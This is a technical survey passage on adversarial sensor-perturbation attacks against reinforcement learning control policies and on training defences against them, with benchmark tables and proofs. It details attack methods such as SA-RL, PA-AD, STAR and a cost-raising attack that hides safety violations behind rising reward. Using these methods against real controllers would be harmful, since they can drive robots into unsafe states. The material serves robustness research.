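The theorem guarantees that an optimal adversary exists, but training may not find it. The adversary must choose one number per sensor reading, which is feasible for 11 readings but very hard for the thousands of pixels in an image. In a later test on Pong, SA-RL lowered a DQN policy's score only from 21 to 20 under an amplitude bound of 0.0002, although other attacks with the same bound made the policy lose.

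### Steering towards a harmful policy

Qiaoben and colleagues compute the attack in two stages. First they train a policy π⁻ on the same task with the reward reversed, so that it learns which actions do the most harm without having to produce false readings. Then, at each state, they use PGD, an ordinary gradient attack, to choose the ξ that brings the victim's action distribution π(·|s + ξ) as close as possible to the fixed target π⁻(·|s).

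They attribute the advantage to the attacks' different assumptions about the victim's future behavior. The critic attack assumes that the victim will behave normally from the next step on, while the two-stage attack assumes that it will behave as badly as π⁻. In the junction example, the second assumption is correct, and the two-stage attack sends the robot down the stairs.

The two-stage attack fails if the energy limit is too tight to carry out its plan. Suppose the adversary could steer the robot into the passage but could not produce the false reading beside the staircase. The attack would still send the robot into the passage, because π⁻ does not account for the limit, and the robot would earn 8, whereas stopping it would have left it with 6. The published proof of the method's advantage also requires that the victim can imitate π⁻ closely.

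The Atari tests of this method bounded the ℓ2 norm of the noise. The formula for the PGD step contains a factor of √n, which implies that the stated noise level ε is a root-mean-square error per input number and that the limit on the norm is ε√n. The table converts ε to this limit on the assumption that the policies read n = 28,224 numbers, as in the early tests by Huang and colleagues.

| Game (DQN policy) | ε | Limit on ‖ξ‖₂ | No attack | Random noise | Best critic or MAD attack | Two-stage, ten steps |
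|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.004 | 0.67 | 20.5 | 19.9 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Qbert | 0.007 | 1.18 | 9,402 | 7,380 | 157.5 | 13.8 |
| Space Invaders | 0.012 | 2.02 | 509 | 217 | 79.5 | 0.0 |
| BeamRider | 0.014 | 2.35 | 2,252 | 976 | 134.2 | 6.6 |

Each figure is an average over only five games, but the gaps are large. In Pong, the simpler attacks had already reached the lowest possible score, −21. In Space Invaders and BeamRider, random noise alone cut the policy's score by more than half, so these limits were generous.

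### Searching over actions instead of readings

A false reading does harm only through the action it causes, and machines usually have far fewer motors than readings. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, used this to shrink the search. Their attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), has two parts. The "director" is a learned network that looks at the true state and names the action it wants the victim to take. The "actor" needs no learning. It uses the policy's weights to find the permitted reading that comes closest:

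ŝ = the reading in B(s) that minimises ‖π(ŝ) − â‖

where â is the action the director named. Nothing is lost by this division for a deterministic policy. Whatever reading the optimal adversary would present, the policy answers it with some action, and the director can name that action.

Under the optimal policy and an energy limit of α, a false reading can change the force on the cart by anything from −2α to 2α. The adversary therefore only has to choose one number in this range at each moment, and would still have to choose only one if the cart had a hundred sensors. In Ant, which has 111 readings and eight motors, the adversary would choose eight numbers instead of 111.

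When the policy is stochastic, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the noise limit allows. Sun and colleagues prove that for any ℓp ball, an optimal attack of this form always exists, so the attacker only needs to search over directions.

The proof for PA-AD assumes that the director and the actor each solve their problems exactly. In practice, the director may converge to a mediocre strategy, and the actor took only a single FGSM step. Under an energy limit, the actor would need to use the normalised gradient and project onto the ball. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD also needs the policy's weights.

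### Losses of undefended policies

The next table lists the average rewards that Sun and colleagues measured for ordinary PPO policies over 50 runs. All the attacks could change each normalised reading by at most ε. The third column converts this bound to ε√n, the limit on ‖ξ‖₂ that would allow the same attacks.

| Task | ε | ε√n | No attack | Random | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
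| Hopper | 0.075 | 0.25 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 0.21 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.62 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 1.58 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The attacks that plan ahead beat the others on every task. PA-AD had its largest advantage on Ant, which has the most sensor readings. On HalfCheetah it did less harm than SA-RL, so it cannot have found the optimal adversary there. The true worst case may be lower than any number in the table.

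Qiaoben and colleagues attacked the same published policies and reduced Hopper's reward to 112 at a slightly smaller bound of 0.07. Their attack did less harm than SA-RL on HalfCheetah (−315 against −658) but more on Ant (−841 against −493).

In their results, RS left Hopper with a reward of 2,808, only slightly lower than under random noise. In the table above, RS left it with 794, using a bound only 7% larger. The difference is probably due to tuning, because the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues reports the best of many settings for RS and SA-RL. A high reward under attack may therefore mean that the policy is robust or that the attack was badly tuned, and a single test is not enough to determine which.

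Other training algorithms produce equally fragile policies. In the 2020 experiments, a DDPG policy that balanced a pendulum scored the full 1,000 without an attack and 92 under the strongest attack at ε = 0.3. On Hopper, at ε = 0.075, the DDPG score fell from 3,302 to 606. Policies trained in the same way can differ greatly, and these figures are for the policy with the median result in 11 training runs.

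### Choosing which sensors to disturb

FGSM moves every reading by the same amount, including readings that hardly matter. The 2025 paper by Zhang, Duan and colleagues tries to correct this with an attack called STAR. It keeps the sign of the gradient but multiplies each channel by a weight:

ξᵢ = ε mᵢ(s) sign(gᵢ)

A network trained to minimise the victim's total reward sorts the channels into important and unimportant for the current state. The attack sets mᵢ to β for the important channels and 1 − β for the rest, with β between 0 and 1. It computes g at a slightly randomised state, again to avoid a flat spot.

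The tests used two simulated four-legged robots with 34 readings each. The table shows how much reward each attack removed, averaged over 20 runs:

| Attack | Aliengo, ε = 0.025 | ANYmal, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| FGSM | 13.0% | 20.6% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 25.5% | 35.8% |
| Best other gradient attack | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| STAR | 33.9% | 45.4% |

FGSM moves all 34 readings by the full ε, which gives a norm of 0.15 on Aliengo and 0.58 on ANYmal. STAR used less energy because every mᵢ is below 1, yet it did more than twice the damage, so spreading energy evenly over the sensors is wasteful.

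It is less clear how much STAR would add under an energy limit. The normalised gradient already gives more energy to channels with larger gradients, so part of STAR's gain may come only from correcting the sign function's failure to do so. The paper notes that researchers often prefer the ℓ2 norm for physical readings, but its attack uses the sign formula. It compares STAR only with random noise and gradient attacks that ignore later time steps, not with SA-RL or PA-AD.

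The paper also derives conditions for a successful attack, but they are uninformative because they depend on the sum, over all actions, of the change in each action's probability. This sum is always zero, since the probabilities add up to one before and after the attack, so the evidence for STAR comes from the experiments.

### Policy smoothness and the harm to safety

Some tasks have a safety cost, such as the number of collisions, that must stay below a limit κ while the controller maximises its reward. An attack that lowers the reward may not endanger anyone, because a robot that stands still gets little reward but causes no collisions. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) therefore studied attacks that raise the cost.

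One of their attacks uses a critic to estimate the cost and picks the sensor reading that leads to the highest expected cost. Another, less obvious attack picks the reading that leads to the highest reward. If breaking the safety limit would increase the reward, the best permitted policy already gets the most reward possible within the limit, so any attack that raises its reward must push it over the limit. An operator who watches only the reward would think the system was improving.

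They also prove how much harm an attack can do. Their bound uses the total variation distance between two action distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. Suppose this distance is at most L times the norm of the change in the reading. The number L then measures how sensitive the policy is, and a smooth policy has a small L. The bound holds for any ℓp norm, so for an energy limit one can insert α directly. If the adversary alters a single reading in state s, the expected discounted cost rises by at most

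2Lα·C·(pₛ + γ/(1 − γ))

where C is the highest possible cost of one step and pₛ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. If the adversary alters every reading, the total is at most

κ + 2Lα·C·(1/(1 − γ) + 4γLα/(1 − γ)²)·(p + γ/(1 − γ))

where p is the largest pₛ of any state.

With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, a run can cost at most 100. If Lα = 0.001, the adversary can shift the action probabilities by at most a tenth of a percentage point. One false reading then adds at most 0.2 to the cost, and false readings throughout the run add at most about 28. Once Lα exceeds about 0.0025, the second bound allows an increase of more than 100, so it is uninformative. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the extra term vanishes when α or L is zero, but this does not show that any real attack comes close to it.

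The bound is also useless for a deterministic policy, because even a slight change in its action raises the total variation distance from 0 to 1.

For small α, the bound on the extra cost grows in proportion to α. Without a safety limit, a smooth optimal policy loses reward only in proportion to α². A safety limit removes this protection because the best safe policy is at a point where more reward would mean more cost, so a small change in action can immediately raise the cost.

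L and α appear in both bounds only as a product, so halving the policy's sensitivity lowers the guaranteed worst case by as much as halving the sensor noise.

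## Training a policy to change little under false observations

Regularisation trains a policy to react less to sensor errors, which is useful because engineers often cannot make the sensors more accurate. The training objective includes a penalty that grows with the largest change in action a permitted false reading could cause. The policy still trains on true readings, so this branch of state-adversarial training does not require running the policy under attack.

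### A bound on the lost reward

The penalty rests on a theorem by Zhang and colleagues. Let V(s) be the policy's value without an adversary and Ṽ(s) its value under the optimal adversary. Let r_max be the largest reward or loss possible in one step. Then, for every state s,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ M · max D_TV(π(·|s′), π(·|ŝ))

where the maximum covers every state s′ and every reading ŝ in its perturbation set. D_TV is the total variation distance from the previous section, and M = 2r_max(1 + γ/(1−γ)²). The proof treats the attacked policy as a second, different policy. It then applies a known limit on how far the values of two policies can differ when their action probabilities are similar.

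Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a missing factor in the proof and corrected the constant to M = 2r_max/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99 the correction hardly matters, since it raises M from 19,802 to 20,000 times r_max. More usefully, they replaced the largest change over all states with the average over the states that the unattacked policy visits, which a training program can estimate from ordinary runs.

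The bound is very loose. At γ = 0.99 the total reward lies between −100 r_max and 100 r_max, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 r_max. The bound reaches 200 r_max when D_TV is only 0.01. It is a reason to penalise changes in the action, but it can't be used to predict how much reward an attack will remove.

### Penalties for three algorithms

For PPO, the total variation distance is awkward to compute, so Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Pinsker's inequality connects them: D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2). If the policy draws its actions from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and a fixed covariance Σ, then

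D_KL = ½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

SA-PPO adds κ times the largest such value over the perturbation set, summed over the sampled states. The weight κ sets the balance between reward and smoothness, and the experiments used six values from 0.003 to 1. The penalty is half the score that the MAD attack maximises, so a test with MAD alone overstates the robustness of a policy trained this way.

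Total variation distance is not useful for a deterministic policy like DDPG's, so SA-DDPG's penalty is calculated as if every action had Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For two actions a distance d apart, D_TV is then about 0.4d/σ. The penalty is therefore proportional to the largest value of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖₂. The paper gives the constant as 0.8, twice the value under the usual definition, but this factor of two can be absorbed into the penalty's weight.

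For a DQN, a false reading does no harm unless it changes the top choice. For the action a* that the network prefers at the true state, SA-DQN penalises

max( Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*), −c )

at the worst ŝ and the best rival action a. Once a* leads every rival by the margin c throughout the perturbation set, the penalty stops falling and the network has nothing more to gain.

All three penalties contain a maximum over readings, which the program must estimate at every training step. For PPO, this is the same search as in the MAD attack, and Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the maximum. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the noisy gradient search from the previous section, finds one bad reading, so it may underestimate the maximum. Convex relaxation replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with linear upper and lower limits. This gives an upper bound on the maximum,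 which training then reduces, and takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary pass. For DQN, projected gradient descent can replace SGLD.

### The penalty under an energy limit

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments with an amplitude bound, but for a small energy limit the inner maximum has a simple formula. Let J = ∂μ/∂s be the matrix of the policy's sensitivities, so that μ(s + ξ) − μ(s) ≈ Jξ. The divergence becomes ½ξᵀJᵀΣ⁻¹Jξ, and its maximum over ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ α is

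½ α² λmax(JᵀΣ⁻¹J)

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. Pinsker's inequality turns this into D_TV ≤ ½α√λmax. If one value of λmax covers every state, the corrected theorem limits the lost reward to about r_max·α·√λmax/(1−γ)².

The formula has the same form as the momentary loss of an optimal policy, ½α²λmax(Jᵀ∇²g J), with Σ⁻¹ in place of ∇²g, the curvature of the action cost. If Σ⁻¹ is proportional to ∇²g, the penalty is proportional to the momentary loss. Otherwise it overweights motors whose actions vary little during training.

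The top eigenvector is the combination of readings with the largest feedback gain, meaning the one the policy reacts to most strongly. Training lowers the gain on that combination until another has an equally large gain, and leaves the weaker gains alone. A policy that controls a single motor reacts to only one combination, and the penalty is then proportional to the sum of the squared gains on the individual readings, so it acts most strongly on large gains. The amplitude version of the penalty is proportional to the square of the sum of their absolute values, so it acts equally on every gain and can reduce unimportant ones to zero.

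The cart shows what lower gains achieve. Suppose training adds 0.1 times the sum of the squared gains to the cost of a run that starts one metre from the mark. The best gains then fall from [1, √3] to about [0.64, 1.02]:

| Gains on position and velocity | Cost of the run without an attack | Squared force error per unit of noise energy | Whole-run cost per unit of energy, long constant error | The same at the worst frequency |
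|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, √3], optimal | 1.73 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| [0.64, 1.02], penalised | 1.80 | 1.45 | 3.5 | 4.8 at 0.63 radians per second |

The penalty reduces the cart's reaction to noise at any one moment by almost two thirds and raises the control cost by 4%. But an adversary that spreads its energy over a whole run, with errors that change sign about every five seconds, does more harm than it would without the penalty. The softer controller corrects deviations more slowly, so they build up. The theorem's large constant allows for this build-up, but the penalty includes only the momentary change. Neural policies probably benefit more from the penalty than this cart does, because training can remove some of their sensitivity without weakening useful feedback.

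Engineers also penalise sensitivity for other reasons, such as to reduce wear on motors. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, report that the original implementation of one such penalty smooths too little because it departs from the theory behind it. With their corrected version, a four-legged robot moved smoothly, used energy efficiently, and coped with sudden changes in its target speed, which is a different test from coping with false readings.

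*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises the change in action from one time step to the next, with a weight that rises steadily during training. The paper hypothesises that nearby states often lead to overlapping next states, in which case the penalty also makes the policy less sensitive to observation noise. An adversary can get around the penalty by falsifying readings in directions in which the machine does not move, because successive true states do not differ in those directions.

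### The first results and later, stronger attacks

The table gives the 2020 results for policies trained with the SGLD version. "Attacked" means the lowest average reward under five attacks: random noise, a critic attack, MAD, RS, and RS combined with MAD. The attacks could change each normalised reading by at most ε. An energy limit of ε√n on ‖ξ‖₂ would permit the same attacks.

| Task and algorithm | ε | ε√n | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Penalised, no attack | Penalised, attacked |
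|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 0.075 | 0.25 | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.05 | 0.21 | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.075 | 1.45 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 0.075 | 0.25 | 3,302 | 606 | 3,068 | 1,609 |
| Ant, DDPG | 0.2 | 2.11 | 1,487 | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 |
| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 423 |

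Neither method of computing the maximum was better on every task. Convex relaxation kept the pendulum's reward at the full 1,000 under attack, but on Humanoid it reached 4,690, compared with 6,074 for SGLD. The penalty also raised the reward in several tasks when there was no attack, most clearly on Humanoid, which is hard to learn.

For DQN, the attack was ten-step projected gradient descent that changed each pixel by at most 1/255, so the perturbation of one 84 × 84 frame could have a norm of up to 0.33. It cut an ordinary policy's score from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. The convex version of SA-DQN scored 21 and 1,232 under the same attack. Convex relaxation can also prove that no permitted perturbation changes a given action. It did so for every action in Pong, which guarantees the score, and for 98.4% of actions in BankHeist but only 47.5% in RoadRunner.

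Later tests showed that SA-PPO's penalty still helped, but by much less than the 2020 attacks had suggested. In December 2025, Li, Lv and colleagues, in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, retrained SA-PPO with the published code and added two learned attackers, SA-RL and PA-AD. On Walker2d, with ε = 0.05 as before, SA-PPO earned a reward of 2,775 under RS, close to the 2020 figure, but only 997 under PA-AD. Ordinary PPO fell to 336 in the same tests.

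### Three penalties and one constraint

Other researchers developed different penalties. Radial computes the ordinary training loss for a pessimistic version of the policy, which gives good actions the lowest probability that a false reading could produce and bad actions the highest. WocaR-RL trains the policy to prefer actions whose value remains high under attack. Experimenters had noticed that both work better with the SA penalty added, and Andam and colleagues tried to explain why.

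For Radial, they prove that the expected reward lost to the optimal adversary is at most

−E[A(s, a)]/(1−γ) + M_A · E[D_TV]

Here the state s comes from running the unattacked policy, the action a comes from the attacked one, and M_A = 2γ·max|A|/(1−γ)². The advantage A is negative for harmful actions, so the first term, which is Radial's objective, adds up the losses at each step along the unattacked policy's trajectory. The second term, the SA penalty, accounts for the attacked policy leaving that trajectory. The two penalties complement each other because the SA penalty doesn't distinguish harmful changes of action from harmless ones, and Radial's term doesn't account for where those changes lead.

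The corresponding bound for WocaR-RL is correct but contains nothing new about WocaR-RL. Its first term is −E[A_wc(s, a)]/(1−γ), where A_wc is the advantage relative to the attacked policy, and s and a come from running the unattacked policy. By a standard identity, this term equals minus the lost reward, which is the quantity being bounded. Moving the term to the other side and halving both sides gives the original SA bound.

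Andam and colleagues then remove the fixed weight. They maximise reward subject to a constraint: an attack may cost at most a fraction η of the current policy's reward. Since nobody can compute the true loss during training, an upper bound C from the theorems takes its place. A Lagrange multiplier λ serves as the weight of the penalty and changes after each batch of runs:

λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − Δ))

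where Δ is the permitted loss and ν a step size. The weight rises while the bound exceeds the permitted loss and falls once it does not. The older methods correspond to a λ that never changes. The researchers call the new ones RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, for "robustness as a constraint".

They tested every policy against 2,328 attackers trained with different settings of RS, SA-RL and PA-AD, at about 1,382 processor-hours per policy and task. Each entry gives the reward without an attack and then the lowest under the three kinds of attack:

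| Task | ε | ε√n | SA penalty | RaC-SA | Radial + SA | RaC-Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.62 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 5,272 / 4,614 | 5,903 / 3,728 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 0.25 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 2,617 / 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 0.21 | 6,129 / 401 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 4,588 / 3,977 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

The adaptive weight made the largest difference on Walker2d, where the SA penalty with a fixed weight failed almost completely. But RaC-Radial did worse on HalfCheetah than Radial without the SA penalty (4,028), and RaC-SA did slightly worse on Hopper than the SA penalty with a fixed weight. Results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation for RaC-Radial on Walker2d was at least 1,333 under every attack.

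The tolerance η does not guarantee a limit on lost reward. On Hopper it was set to 20%, but the strongest attacks removed 53% of RaC-SA's reward and 43% of RaC-Radial's. The constraint applies to discounted reward while the tests measured undiscounted reward, which may explain part of the difference. The bound is also too loose for the constraint to work as stated. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.2, the constraint would hold only if the average D_TV were below 0.001. In practice η must be tuned, and lowering it did not always make the policy more robust. RaC-Radial's reward on HalfCheetah under RS was 4,680 with η at 20% but only 888 at 10%.

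### Penalising the whole set of actions

Both SGLD and a trained adversary look for single bad readings, and may miss the worst. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, pass the entire perturbation set through the network instead. They describe it as a zonotope, a set of the form

{ c + Gβ : every entry of β lies between −1 and 1 }

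with centre c and a matrix G whose columns are called generators. Under an amplitude bound, the starting set has its centre at the true state s and G = εI. The method, built on DDPG, then works as follows:

1. A linear layer with weights W turns c into Wc plus the layer's constant term, and G into WG, without any error.
2. A nonlinear layer would bend the set, so the method encloses the result in a slightly larger zonotope with extra generators.
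3. The final zonotope contains every action that any permitted reading could cause.
4. Training moves the centre towards actions that the critic rates highly, and adds a penalty proportional to the logarithm of the set's diameter.

A logarithm falls by the same amount each time the diameter halves, so the incentive to shrink the set remains however small the set gets. The SA-PPO penalty depends on the square of the change, so it weakens as the change gets smaller. This difference may be one reason why set-based training can produce overcautious policies. The variant that needs less computation, SA-PC, propagates sets only through the policy (SA here stands for "set-based actor"). The other variant, SA-SC, also propagates them through the critic to penalise the spread in estimated reward.

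The tests used reachability analysis, which encloses every state the machine could reach under any permitted sensor error and so proves a lower limit on the reward. On a pendulum, a navigation task and a quadrotor that moves only up and down, set-based policies could pass verification with sensor errors up to nine times larger. Each proof also covers an instantaneous energy bound of α = ε, because the ball of errors within that bound lies inside the box of permitted errors.

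Policies trained against particular attacks, including MAD, withstood those attacks, but their proved limits were no better than those of ordinary policies. Reachability analysis overestimates what can go wrong, especially for networks not trained for verification, so this result doesn't show that the policies were fragile. The advantage of set-based training was not limited to zonotopes, however. Four verification programs could all verify the set-based navigation policy, while only two could verify the ordinary one. The researchers' own program needed 2 seconds for the set-based policy and 423 seconds for the ordinary one.

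SA-PC took less than twice as long to train as ordinary DDPG, and SA-SC took about five times as long. The SA-PC quadrotor withstood larger errors than any other but climbed to its target more slowly. Wendl and colleagues could test Hopper only with random noise and MAD, because current verification programs cannot handle the dynamics of the MuJoCo robots.

### Does robustness have to cost performance?

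The slower quadrotor and the cart's extra 4% suggest that a robust policy must give up some nominal performance. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable, largely because they make different assumptions.

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that an optimal robust policy need not exist. In their example, which has three states and two actions, action 2 earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and action 1 earns it in the other two. With γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 in every state. The adversary may report any state as any other, so it can make this policy choose wrongly every time and reduce its value to 0. A policy that chooses either action with equal probability has a value of 50 in every state, since false readings cannot influence it. One that always takes action 1 has a value of 100 in the second and third states but 0 in the first. No memoryless,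 stationary policy can match the best of these values under attack in all three states at once.

This argument depends on an extremely strong adversary and a demanding definition of "optimal". In a finite example like this one, a best policy does exist if the engineer fixes how likely the machine is to start in each state. If the machine always starts in the second state, the best policy is to take action 1 every time.

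Li, Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for a weaker adversary in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (February 2025). They allow only false readings that leave the optimal action unchanged, a setting they call an intrinsic state-adversarial Markov decision process (ISA-MDP). They also assume a finite set of actions and a bounded, continuous range of states. Under these assumptions, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy, because it responds to every permitted reading with the correct action.

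The argument therefore depends on how often a real adversary would be limited in this way. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that exceptions occur only within a distance ε of a tie between actions or a jump in the optimal value. They estimate the volume of these states at roughly εᵈ, where d is the number of readings. This estimate is right if the ties are isolated points, but ties usually form the boundary between regions where different actions are best, and the volume then shrinks only in proportion to ε. A policy may also spend much of its time in these states even if their volume is small. For example, a controller that balances a pendulum may stay near the line where its best action changes.

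For continuous actions, the assumption leaves the adversary unable to do any harm. The cart's best force stays the same only if the error points along (√3/2, −1/2), the direction already known to be harmless. The result therefore supports the claim of robustness without lost performance far more for a game with a few buttons than for a robot with continuous motors.

The same paper suggests why policies are fragile even in tasks where robustness should be possible without losing reward. Training makes the average error of Q small, but this still allows large errors in very thin regions. If such regions lie closer together than ε, almost every state has a false reading nearby that triggers a wrong action, even though the policy makes few mistakes without an attack. The researchers give an example where this happens for any average-type error, however small. Limiting the largest error confines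 the danger to states near a tie between actions. A DQN they trained with this aim scored about the same with and without a ten-step attack in four Atari games.

The December 2025 paper by Li, Lv and colleagues assumes the ISA-MDP, so ordinary and robust training share the same best policy. It examines why training doesn't find that policy. Gradient methods stop at any policy that small changes can't improve. The paper's convergence proof guarantees only such a stopping point, and it assumes a smooth problem and a nearly optimal adversary. Training against the strongest adversary sharply lowers the objective wherever the policy is fragile, so good policies lie beyond regions of low reward that gradient steps can't cross. In a two-state example, about a third of starting policies ended at a poor solution.

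Their remedy, BAR-PPO, uses a milder adversary during training. It picks the reading that maximises the KL divergence, the same inner problem as in SA-PPO, but the policy then learns from the reward of acting on that reading. The method also mixes in ordinary PPO updates. Under a small energy limit, this adversary would choose the top eigenvector of JᵀΣ⁻¹J, with either sign. The entries below give the reward without an attack and then the lowest under six attacks:

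| Task | ε | ε√n | Ordinary PPO | Strongest adversary in training | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 0.25 | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 0.21 | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.62 | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 1.58 | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BAR-PPO recovered most or all of the nominal reward and was also more robust, so much of the loss of reward in the fifth column came from the training method. However, these robots have continuous actions, so it cannot be confirmed from the table that robustness and optimality agree in principle. BAR-PPO still lost between 34% and 64% of its reward under the strongest attack.

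The 2026 tests by Andam and colleagues show how much the loss of reward without an attack varies. On Walker2d, adding the SA penalty to WocaR-RL lowered the reward without an attack from 6,403 to 4,800 but raised the reward under the strongest attack from 185 to 4,444. On Hopper, the reward with RaC-SA was 1,280 lower than with the fixed SA penalty when there was no attack, and no higher when there was one.

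## Training against an active adversary

The penalties in the previous section do not disturb the training runs. An adversary that interferes during training exposes the policy to the consequences of disturbances, so the policy can learn to avoid states where a disturbance would be disastrous. But an adversary that is too strong can stop the policy from learning its task at all.

### Value iteration with energy-bounded disturbances

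Lutter and colleagues turned their closed-form perturbations into a training method called robust fitted value iteration (rFVI). It requires a model of the machine, and a neural network represents the value function V. Each round has four steps:

1. Take a batch of states from a dataset.
2. Simulate the machine for a short time from each state. At every moment, the gradient of V gives both the controller's best action and the most harmful disturbances.
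3. Add the rewards collected on the way to the network's current value for the state reached.
4. Adjust the network towards these totals.

Four adversaries act at once, disturbing the state, the action, the observation and the model's parameters. The first three disturbances have energy limits of the form ‖ξ‖₂ ≤ α, and the parameter disturbance has an amplitude limit. A random process varies the strength of the energy-limited disturbances so that the policy does not adapt to one fixed worst case.

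The task was to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it, either on a cart (the cartpole) or on a rotating arm (the Furuta pendulum). An offline version of rFVI, trained on states from the machine's whole range, learned the task against adversaries with their full perturbation sets. An online version, trained only on states from its own recent runs, began to fail when the adversaries had more than 0.3 of their full sets on the cartpole and more than 0.1 on the Furuta pendulum. If these fractions scale the norms, the energies are 9% and 1% of the full limits. In online training, the adversaries kept the pendulum from balancing, so the policy never found the high rewards at the top, whereas the offline dataset contained upright states from the start.

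The table gives mean total rewards, with the share of successful runs on the real machines in brackets. The second method is the same algorithm without adversaries, and the third is PPO trained with randomly varied model parameters.

| Method | Cartpole, simulated | Cartpole, real | Furuta, simulated | Furuta, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFVI, offline | −27.1 | −74.1 (100%) | −41.3 | −278.0 (100%) |
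| No adversaries | −24.2 | −143.7 (73%) | −27.7 | −82.1 (100%) |
| PPO, varied parameters | −44.8 | −143.8 (40%) | −48.5 | −80.6 (100%) |

On the real cartpole, rFVI's stronger corrections overcame friction in the drive and kept the cart centred. On the Furuta pendulum, they switched rapidly between large forces in opposite directions, which made the arm chatter. Balancing accounted for about 90% of rFVI's action cost on the pendulum, compared with 10% for the version without adversaries. Lutter and colleagues attribute the chattering to small delays in the control loop and very low friction.

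Those delays have the same effect as small false sensor readings, because a delayed controller responds to where the machine was a moment ago. At 5 radians per second, a delay of 2 milliseconds is equivalent to an angle error of 0.01 radians. The chattering therefore suggests that training against all four adversaries made this policy more sensitive to at least one kind of observation error.

The other hardware tests added weights to the pendulum or shifted its balance. rFVI's best runs hardly changed, although its failure rate on the cartpole rose slightly with the heavier pendulums. These tests show robustness to errors in the assumed mass. No experiment tested sensor noise by itself or trained with only the observation adversary. That adversary also shifts the equations of motion instead of altering the sensor reading.

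### Learning the adversary alongside the policy

Without a model of the machine, the adversary has to learn by trial and error. Earlier researchers trained policies on readings altered by gradient attacks, but the 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues found that this did not reliably improve robustness. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which uses the much stronger SA-RL attack. It repeats two phases:

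1. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary to minimise its reward.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the policy on the altered readings.

In the second phase, the policy can no longer determine the true state from the current reading alone, so the problem is partially observable, and earlier readings and actions become useful. In the small grid from the 2021 paper, a policy that uses its history reaches the goal under the same adversary that stops the ordinary policy from reaching it. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their robots' policies an LSTM, a network with memory, and found it more robust than a network without one.

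If the cart's position reading jumps by 10 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, a policy with memory could reject the reading, because the cart would have to be moving at 10 m/s. But the policy can't use the history of the cart's motion to detect a reading that has been wrong by 10 centimetres from the start, because the cart moves the same way everywhere on the track.

PA-ATLA replaces SA-RL with PA-AD, the attack by Sun and colleagues that searches over actions instead of readings. Both ATLA and PA-ATLA need extra runs to train the adversary. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) timed their own implementations on HalfCheetah. ATLA took 2.1 times as long as ordinary PPO, PA-ATLA took 3.9 times as long, and the SA-PPO penalty took 1.9 times as long.

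A policy may also overfit to the adversary it trained with. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) observed that a Walker2d robot trained with PA-ATLA hopped on one leg. The robot earned a high reward under attack, but they suspected that it had overfitted to one attacker. A robot trained with their own method learned to lower its body.

### Estimating the worst case without a second agent

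That method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), trains a critic instead of an adversary. Let A_adv(s) be the set of actions that some permitted false reading at state s could cause. The critic Q learns to satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

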